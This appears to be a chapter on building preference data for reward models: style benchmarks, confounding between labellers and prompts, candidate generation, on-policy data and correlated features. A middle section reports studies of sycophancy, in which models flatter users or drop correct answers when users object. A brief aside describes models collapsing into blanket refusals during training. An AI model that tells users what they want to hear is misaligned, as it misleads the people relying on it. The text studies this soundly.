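If a reward model has learned that the right style depends on the request, its ranking of the same responses should change when the request does. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark to test this. They started with ordinary prompts and had language models write four responses to each, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four new prompts, each designed to make a different response the only suitable choice. For a question about armed robbery, it wrote a prompt requesting a precise legal definition to suit a terse, formal response, and one about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop to suit a casual, wordy response. With two paraphrases of each new prompt, the benchmark contains 13,164 prompts and 4,388 responses in 1,097 sets.

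Every response is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the better response in exactly 50% of pairs and the best of four in 25% of cases. Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 70% on pairs and 49% on the best of four. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest on pairs but ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time. A general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank the responses, was about as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

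Reward models therefore use stylistic instructions, but unreliably, even when a prompt states them much more plainly than users normally would. Their training data may contain too few prompts with such instructions, though Zhou and Li didn't examine it. They also didn't ask people which responses they preferred. The benchmark counts a response as right if a model wrote the prompt for it. Other models checked every set and people inspected a fifth of them, but some of the reward models' apparent errors may still be errors in the benchmark.

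The same construction could be useful for training data. Each style wins equally often across a set of four prompts, so a reward model can't lower its loss by learning that formal or detailed answers are better in general, and has to use the request to predict which answer is preferred.

### When the writer also judges the answers

On comparison websites and in HH-RLHF, people judge the answers to their own prompts, which allows the confounding described earlier. In the medical expert example, expertise influences both the prompt, which shapes the responses, and the person's choice between them. The record doesn't show whether a technical answer won because the question needed it or because an expert was asking.

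Suppose doctors write 80% of a dataset's questions about drug interactions and choose the technical answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The technical answer is then chosen in 70% of these comparisons. If only 10% of the finished chatbot's users are doctors, and doctors and other users ask such questions equally often, users would choose the technical answer only 35% of the time.

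But if doctors continue to ask 80% of these questions, 70% is the correct average and the confounding does no harm. It causes errors when the mix of people asking these questions changes, for instance when a product spreads from specialists to the general public. Doctors often word their questions differently from other people, so a reward model can learn to treat the two groups' questions differently, which reduces these errors, if the data contains enough questions from both.

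If prompts were assigned at random, doctors would judge the same share of every kind of question. With one doctor in every ten labellers, the technical answer would then win 35% of the comparisons about drug interactions, as it would among the public.

### An experiment with HH-RLHF

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation with HH-RLHF shows how much such a link between people and prompts can harm a reward model. The dataset's workers never judged the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests or the helpfulness of answers to provocations. Another team had already filled these gaps with synthetic labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used both sets of labels to vary the share of prompts that matched the labeller's goal. At a share of 1.0, every prompt matches, as in the original dataset, while at 0.5 the type of prompt is unrelated to the goal.

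They trained three designs of reward model on 30,000 comparisons at each of six shares. All three took as input a fixed numerical representation of the text from an existing language model, together with the labeller's goal:

- The basic design feeds the text and the goal into one network, which outputs a score.
- The design with separate heads first processes the text without the goal. It then passes the result to one of two small output networks, one for each goal. The reasoning is that a response has the same features whoever is judging it, and only their importance changes.
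- The adversarial design adds a further network that tries to guess the labeller's goal from the processed text. Training adjusts the shared layers to predict the choices well and to make this guess fail.

The objective for the shared layers in the adversarial design is:

minimise (preference loss − λ × loss of the guessing network)

The researchers set λ to 1. When goals and prompt types nearly coincide, anything in the processed text that reveals the prompt type also reveals the goal. Penalising such information makes the output networks less likely to use the prompt type as a shortcut.

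| Share of matching prompts in training | Basic, mismatched prompts | Separate heads, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

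When the training data contained only matching prompts, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched ones, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the basic one. If nobody with a certain goal has judged a certain kind of prompt, a more elaborate design can't supply the missing judgements. An ordinary test set would have hidden this failure, because the adversarial design got its best score (68.4%) on matching prompts.

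Including a minority of mismatched prompts helped a great deal. With one prompt in five mismatched, the adversarial design reached 61.3% accuracy on mismatched prompts, about three quarters of the way from its worst result to its best, while its accuracy on matching prompts fell by only half a point. It also beat the basic design by 4.6 points on mismatched prompts, so the choice of design does matter once the data includes some of them.

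These models were trained on data that recorded each labeller's goal, which few real datasets do. Without that information, a developer can't train separate heads for different goals or give the guessing network a target to predict. The result also comes from synthetic labels and only two goals, so the one-in-five share may not apply to other datasets.

### Prompts that carry an opinion

A prompt can also contain the opinion of the person who will judge the responses. Someone who asks why vaccines are dangerous may choose the response that accepts the premise. A reward model trained on many such choices may give higher scores to sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong.

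Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were the first to publish a well-known search for sycophancy in preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness task on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then used a logistic regression on these features to predict which response the labellers chose. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances.

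The "user" in HH-RLHF was the labeller, so this analysis can't show whether people reward agreement with themselves or with users in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, separate these two possibilities. A labeller may choose the more supportive answer out of kindness to the user, without sharing the user's belief, or may share a mistaken belief and choose the answer that confirms it. People who judge answers to their own prompts always share the writer's beliefs, while independent labellers only sometimes do. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that self-labelling produces more sycophantic reward models.

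If they are right, independent labelling would reduce sycophancy without eliminating it. Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to 266 misconceptions that someone else supposedly held. In each pair, one answer corrected the misconception and the other argued for it persuasively. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. AI labellers can also favour sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to an AI model's choices rewarded sycophancy, even though the written principles guiding those choices explicitly discouraged it.

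Balancing the opinions in the prompts wouldn't solve this either. As Shapira and colleagues point out, if people on both sides of an issue prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to agree with whoever is asking. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user.

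Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured how much responses agree with the user in three datasets that were written and labelled in different ways. They had a language model grade each response for agreement, then compared the grades of chosen and rejected responses.

| Dataset | Whose prompts the labellers judged | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | Agrees more, ignoring ties |
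|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Their own | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Their own | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Some assigned, some their own | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In both datasets where people judged their own prompts, they chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time when the responses differed in agreement. In Community Alignment the figure was close to 50%. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their labellers, instructions and topics. Who wrote the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because when users made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, the excess of choices for the more agreeable response was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 3 in HH-RLHF.

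Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. A good answer should agree with a true claim, and in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment this preference was stronger for true factual claims than for false moral or personal ones. *ELEPHANT* (2025) likewise found a limited effect in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

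When most claims in the prompts are true, the agreeable answer is usually correct, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. The same problem arises when length tracks quality, as discussed earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, which in practice means including enough prompts with false claims, together with responses that correct them.

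A chatbot's sycophancy may not come from its preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

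In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) agree that fine-tuned models give up correct answers when users object. They report that models rarely do this before fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues measured rates of 59% to 78% at that stage. Neither team varied who wrote the prompts or labelled the answers, so their results don't settle the conjecture about self-labelling.

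### Own prompts, assigned prompts and recorded goals

Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. The main argument for self-labelling is that anyone else has to guess what the writer wanted, as InstructGPT's labellers did. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that outside readers missed many of the emotions that writers had labelled in their own posts. Even with emotions grouped into broad categories, a typical reader identified 60% of those the writer reported if the two were demographically similar, and 56% if they were not. Judging responses is a different task, but it also depends on guessing what someone meant.

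The other argument for having the same person write and label is that, in a live conversation, the next message has to come from someone who has read the chosen response. Lambert considers multi-turn conversations impractical if the writer can't label. Public comparison sites depend on this arrangement. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that visitors to compar:IA write a prompt, continue the conversation for as long as they like and then vote. By July 2026, the site had collected more than 137,000 votes in French with a clear winner.

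Wang and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. They took finished conversations, replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with new ones from other models, and asked three to five independent labellers to judge only the last reply. This lets several people judge the same pair, which is impossible if only the writer may label it. But the user's later messages were reactions to the original replies, which the labellers never saw, so a request like "make the second point shorter" may refer to a point that is no longer in the conversation.

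Random assignment sends medical questions to people who can't tell whether the answers are correct. Sending those questions only to doctors makes the labels better informed but brings back the confounding, so the trained model may give patients answers written for doctors.

Recording the writer's goal lets a developer keep self-written prompts and compare people who wanted the same thing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from background information and past conversations. Recording goals only works if people with each goal have judged enough kinds of prompt, since at a share of 1.0 Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models failed even when given every labeller's goal.

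The question also has to be specific. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what PRISM's participants said they valued with the responses they rewarded. People's requests about length matched the weight they gave it, but information about individuals improved predictions of their next choice only slightly, at least with the short histories available. "I need two sentences I can read out to a patient" is therefore likely to be more useful than a general statement that the writer values clarity. Asking for the goal before the writer sees the responses would keep the choice from influencing the answer.

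For a developer who needs live conversations, the most practical compromise is to mix labellers' own prompts with assigned ones. Writers label their own conversations, and the developer sends a random portion of the same pairs, with any recorded goal, to other labellers. In the HH-RLHF experiment, a fifth of the data brought most of the benefit. The developer could also use the pairs with both kinds of label to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture directly, because only the judge differs. If writers choose the agreeable answer more often than the other labellers do, particularly where the writer's claim is false, self-labelling is adding to the sycophancy.

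## Generating responses that differ in the ways that matter

After collecting prompts, developers choose which answers labellers will see for each one. They want the answers to differ, because labellers' choices can show a preference for a feature only if the answers differ in that feature. They also want the answers to resemble what the policy will write, because the reward model will later score the policy's answers. These aims conflict because one model's answers to the same prompt are usually similar.

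### Four ways to produce candidates

The simplest method is temperature sampling, which draws several responses from one model independently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The temperature τ controls how random the draw is:

probability of token i at temperature τ ∝ pᵢ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens from its own probabilities. Near 0, it almost always writes the most likely token, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more common. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

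Responses sampled from the same model usually differ in wording and detail and, on hard questions, in whether they are correct, but they are often alike in everything else. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) sampled four replies from GPT-4o to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. As models improve, their responses may become more alike in correctness too. For *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark that tests how well reward models pick the best of 16 answers to a question, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got too many right.

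Sampling from many models adds differences in ability, length and style. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) points out, for example, that the responses in UltraFeedback come from models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones whose answers are often poor. PRISM sampled the opening responses of each conversation from 21 models at a temperature of 1. In later turns, it used temperature sampling from only the model that the labeller had preferred at the start. Using many models adds little variation in features that the models share, and the reward model can take a shortcut by learning to recognise the better model's style.

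A developer can also ask a model to write responses that differ in a chosen way. Lambert describes requesting a poem about a goldfish twice, once with the rule that every sentence must start with "g" and once without, and marking the poem that follows the rule as chosen. Such a request may change more than the developer intended. In Lambert's example, the poem written without the rule was also worse. Malik and colleagues told models to put subtle factual errors into some answers, and reward models detected these more easily than errors that had occurred unprompted. A reward model trained on planted errors may therefore learn little about the mistakes a policy will actually make.

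Finally, people can write responses that no model would. In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each of five countries to write the answers they would have liked to receive to four prompts, and used these to check which values mattered to people. Writing a response takes much more effort than choosing one, and the result may be very different from the policy's output. Editing a model's response is quicker and can change one feature at a time, but edited pairs may not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

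| Method | Tends to vary | Tends to leave constant |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling from one model | Wording, detail, correctness on hard questions | Tone, values, general approach |
| Sampling from many models | Ability, length, style | Values and assumptions common to the models |
| Prompting one model for variety | Whatever the request names, or whatever the model takes it to mean | Anything the model doesn't think of |
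| People writing or editing | Whatever the writers care about | Whatever the writers share; in edited pairs, everything but the edit |

### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people to find out whether models' default answers cover what people want. They used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. The researchers selected the other three from the same model's attempts to express different values.

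For 70% of the prompts, those three answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice, and accept social change more readily.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise autonomy, diversity, the environment and a say in public decisions.

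Two of the answers expressed opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced. Zhang and colleagues scored a choice as 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, these averages spread in all directions from the balanced midpoint. The five countries barely differed on these everyday prompts.

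The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely at a temperature of 1. A GPT-4o labeller compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen. The labeller matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. French, Italian and Portuguese answers were similar but more scattered, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

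According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The calculation leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, so it doesn't show that the models' answers suit only 41% of people. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. Excluding it was reasonable because it usually gave people a second secular-rational or self-expression option, but many people evidently preferred an ordinary answer to one written to express a value.

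The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default as often on these as on the others, the average American's two scores are based on five or six choices in total. Averages of so few choices would vary widely even if everyone had the same tastes, so some of the apparent variety among people is noise. But noise doesn't explain why people's scores centre on the balanced answer while the models' scores lie to one side of it.

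Measuring what a set of four responses contains is more useful to someone building a dataset. With temperature sampling, a set included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged over the models. If the chance of a traditional response were the same for every prompt, 15% per set would mean about 4% per response, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. At that rate, a developer would need sets of 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. The chance actually varies between prompts, so the sets would have to be even larger.

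Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction didn't name any of the values being measured, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%. When asked this way about procrastination, GPT-4o offered to talk through the task in one response, suggested working for just five minutes in another, and defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation in a third.

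Raising the sampling temperature doesn't have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses at temperatures between 0 and 1. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, but a model can express the same attitude in many different words.

### Changing only the responses

To find out whether this variety affects what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from the same opening prompts in PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They differed in where the candidate responses came from:

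- Llama 3.3 70B, sampled independently at a temperature of 1
- PRISM's original 21 models, also sampled independently at a temperature of 1
- Llama 3.3 70B, asked for a set of diverse responses in one request

A labeller based on GPT-4o then chose the response in each set that best expressed one of the four values. It compared the responses two at a time, in both orders, and recorded a tie if the order changed its choice. The researchers used several methods to train two Llama models on the results. They measured a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the same labeller judged that the trained model's answer expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. A win rate of 50% indicates no overall change in how strongly the answers expressed the value.

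The table gives the win rates for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The two figures in each cell are for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Value to be learned | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8%, 51.0% | 52.7%, 51.9% | 70.1%, 64.0% |
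| Traditional | 48.9%, 49.8% | 56.3%, 52.9% | 81.2%, 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 67.6%, 59.0% | 63.2%, 61.5% | 95.8%, 87.1% |
| Survival | 50.9%, 58.1% | 61.6%, 60.0% | 80.8%, 85.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuned models' results as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70–90%. Across all three fine-tuning methods, the average win rate was 53% with independent samples from one model, 56% with independent samples from 21 models, and 75% with diverse sets, which came from asking one model for varied responses. Some results with diverse sets were much weaker, and the lowest for secular-rational values was 55%.

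The datasets had different response distributions but the same prompt distribution and labeller's rule. Differences in the results must therefore come from the responses, provided the training was also the same. It was nearly the same for DPO. When training with GRPO on the independently sampled datasets, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the models otherwise collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. That stronger penalty could account for part of the gap in the GRPO results.

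On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the labeller was right 86% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% for survival against self-expression. These errors weaken the conclusion less than one might expect, because the same labeller both chose the training responses and judged the trained models. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn this labeller's preference, whatever it is. When the four responses were sampled independently, the models mostly didn't learn it, because the responses were often about equal on the value in question, and a random choice between equal responses teaches a model nothing.

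It is less clear how much diverse sets would help with human labels, because this labeller considered only one value at a time. A person also weighs accuracy, clarity and length, so a preference for traditional values would affect their choices less, and a model would need more records to learn it. The win rate also doesn't measure whether the trained models still gave good answers, since a model could win by mentioning religion in its packing advice.

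The evidence for diverse sets also covers only two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their positive result more than their negative one. If independent samples fail even on two of the broadest differences in human values, they will probably fail on subtler ones, but the success of diverse sets on those two is weaker evidence that they would succeed on others.

Another limit is that the model determines which differences appear in the responses. If it omits a viewpoint, or presents it only as a caricature, labellers never see a version that its holders would accept. The model may also add values where nobody wanted them. A likely example is the mostly irrelevant emphasis on sustainability in Community Alignment, where most responses were generated this way.

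Li and Khashabi also asked a model for variety, and found a more direct drawback. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 60,000 prompts, then prompted it repeatedly for different answers, up to four in all. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and they trained Llama on these pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 24.4% to 21.4%. Training on answers from ordinary sampling instead raised it to 26.9% at a temperature of 1, 26.8% at 2 and 26.2% at 3. The researchers read the varied responses and found that most were worse than ordinary ones.

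Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model had learned a value, while Li and Khashabi measured general quality, so their results are compatible. Asking for variety can both make a preference learnable and lower the average quality of the responses. A developer should therefore check the quality of varied responses before paying people to compare them.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries. By the researchers' count, PRISM has 27,172 comparisons and HH-RLHF has 169,352. In each Community Alignment comparison, a labeller chose among four responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. At the start of a conversation, three responses came from a request for diverse values and the fourth was a default answer. In later turns, all four came from a request for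 diverse values.

Some opening prompts came from a list of 1,146 that Llama drafted and professionals translated into the other languages. Labellers wrote the remaining opening prompts and all the later messages in their conversations, which lasted two to four turns. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the dataset can see how much they disagreed. About 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English, and 44% include a written reason for the choice.

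Because the opening set includes the model's ordinary answer, researchers can measure how often people prefer it, which they couldn't do if every response were deliberately varied. Later turns leave it out, so labellers there may be choosing among four answers that the model would seldom give unprompted.

The responses vary in values, but they all come from one Llama model, so they share whatever consistent errors and habits it has. They also can't train a reward model to distinguish a strong model's reasoning from a weak one's. For a developer training a different model, they are also off-policy.

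### Why a reward model needs the policy's own responses

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data strictly means data from the latest version of the policy, which is the model in training. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Responses from outside that family are off-policy.

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't change this. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that longer is worse. If the starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the reward model learns that longer is better and ranks every pair correctly. Training the policy with this reward model then pushes its answers towards 300 or 400 words,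 where the same rule ranks every pair incorrectly. Another million pairs from the starting model would only confirm the rule. A more flexible reward model could represent the turning point at 200 words, but it would have no examples to learn it from.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) state in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the scores that best fit the starting model's responses generally don't best fit the current policy's. The final policy can therefore be suboptimal even with unlimited labels and training.

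The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses. Developers do this in rounds, and Lambert mentions that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages. This is hard to organise because a typical contract runs for about six weeks, buyers may have to book skilled labellers weeks ahead, and data that a team can't use promptly becomes outdated as the policy changes. Lambert also describes teams that reach the last weeks of a contract without a better model and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they don't trust.

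Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model without any new labels. They kept the old pairs but gave more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to write. With π for the current policy and π₀ for the model that wrote the responses, the weight of a pair is:

weight = [π(r⁺ | p) · π(r⁻ | p)] / [π₀(r⁺ | p) · π₀(r⁻ | p)]

The prompt and label distributions cancel from this ratio because only the response distribution has changed. The method retrains the reward model with new weights every 100,000 training samples, then continues training the policy. A large reward model, rather than people, labelled the pairs and judged the results. On a summarisation task, the method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. Three other models improved by 9 to 28 points on the same task, but the gains on a chatbot task were only about three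 points.

Most of that gain may come from a change to the drift penalty rather than from the weights. The researchers made the penalty measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. In a separate run on the summarisation task, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also very mild. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Weighting also can't help with a behaviour that appears in none of the old pairs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models (2025)* reports that continually adapting a reward model to the policy's current responses made training faster and the trained policy better.

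### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues studied a different kind of match, between the policy and the language model on which the reward model is built. They trained the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy was Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability before PPO. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers that the policy generated before PPO.

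| Reward models | Score on REWARDBENCH 2 | Score when picking from 16 answers | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3, with Tulu's preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu 3, with only Skywork's preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 built on Tulu 3, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

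The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, yet they barely improved the policy. One reward model trained on reversed labels did as well as the best of them. Among the nine that matched the policy, gaps of almost 19 points on the benchmark hardly affected the result. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

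The mismatch is surprisingly small, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Since the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the untrained policy's answers, their errors probably became harmful only as training moved the policy towards answers that the reward models overrated. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found the same gap when they repeated the training with a weaker drift penalty.

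Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, cites it in his textbook as evidence that on-policy *data* is important, but the experiment supports this only indirectly. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on the same preference data as several of the matching ones, and the policy still reached only 56.4 with it, so the labelled responses can't explain that gap. They might explain the lower scores with Skywork's data, since Tulu's data includes responses by Tulu 3 itself. But the two datasets also have different prompts, and Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to those. Lambert himself writes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

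Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on. They compared how reward models ranked eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked responses from that model or its family higher than other reward models did, regardless of the preference data used to train them. A developer who mixes the policy's responses with those of other models can therefore get a biased reward model even if the labels are unbiased.

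### Combining on-policy responses with variety

Li and Khashabi compared the two kinds of data directly. They used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs from the model itself, pairs from UltraFeedback's pool of models, or half of each, always with the same number of pairs. A reward model labeled the pairs. The table shows each trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

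| Model and source of prompts | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

On-policy and off-policy pairs were about equally good overall, and the mixture was better in all four cases. But the results varied by task. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback prompts, on-policy pairs were better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while off-policy pairs were better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. This makes sense if a model's answers to the same problem differ mainly in correctness, while its stories from the same prompt hardly differ in ways that matter to readers.

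Variety may not be the main reason mixing worked. UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4 and other models stronger than the ones being trained. The reward model gave the mixed responses a much higher average score (−3.4) than ordinary samples at a temperature of 1 (−9.4). When Li and Khashabi kept only the best-scoring 40% of the off-policy pairs and mixed these with on-policy ones, the results improved again. They conclude that diversity alone doesn't help if it comes with lower quality. Their labels and tests came from AI models, and DPO uses no separate reward model, so the best proportion for a reward model trained on human labels could differ from one half.

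Asking the policy itself for a diverse set of answers keeps the model's vocabulary and habits, but answers that it gives only under a special instruction are, strictly speaking, off-policy. If a traditional answer has a 4% chance in ordinary use, the reward model will rarely have to score it at first. Such answers become important if training makes them more common, or if the developer wants the finished chatbot to give them to the people who prefer them.

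Most developers can reasonably fill part of each set with ordinary samples from the current policy and the rest with responses that vary in features they choose in advance. On mathematics and coding, most of the set can be ordinary samples, as long as some are right and some wrong. On advice, writing and questions of value, more of the responses should be deliberately varied. The opening sets in Community Alignment combine one ordinary response with three varied ones, though nobody has shown that this is the right ratio.

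The developer can test the design before hiring labellers. Zhang and colleagues' measure of coverage needs only a few hundred prompts, a set of responses to each, and an AI model to count how many sets contain each feature of interest. If only 15% of the sets contain a kind of answer that many users would choose, the developer should change how the responses are generated before buying labels.

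## Pairing responses so that the reason for a choice can be told

Once the responses vary enough, the developer has to decide which ones labellers will compare. Labels don't record why a response was chosen, so a reward model may learn to give higher scores for any feature that accompanies quality in the pairs.

Suppose a developer has four answers to a medical question. Two are accurate, one in bullet points and one in paragraphs, and two are inaccurate, in the same two formats. Of the six possible pairs, two differ only in accuracy and two only in format. The fifth pairs the accurate answer in paragraphs with the inaccurate one in bullet points, and the sixth pairs the accurate answer in bullet points with the inaccurate one in paragraphs. A developer who collects labels only for the sixth pair can't tell whether people wanted accuracy or bullet points, even with a thousand labels. Labeling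 the other five pairs would settle the question without any new answers.

### Features that go together

In the earlier example with quality and length, the two features matched perfectly. Real features usually overlap only in part, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what a partial overlap costs. They used the responses in UltraFeedback, which come with scores from an AI model for truthfulness and for following instructions. They then made their own labels, so that they knew exactly what a reward model ought to learn:

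value of a response = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The response with the higher value won, and ties were broken at random. The reward models received the texts and the labels but not the two scores.

The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 response pairs each. In the first, the difference in truthfulness between the two responses was unrelated to the difference in instruction-following. In the other three, the correlations between these differences were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The researchers then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on a set containing only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The correlation in that second test set was −0.8.

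| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points from the first row to the last, while accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by almost seven. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would hardly notice a problem. (Conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation, presumably because the two features partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in value.)

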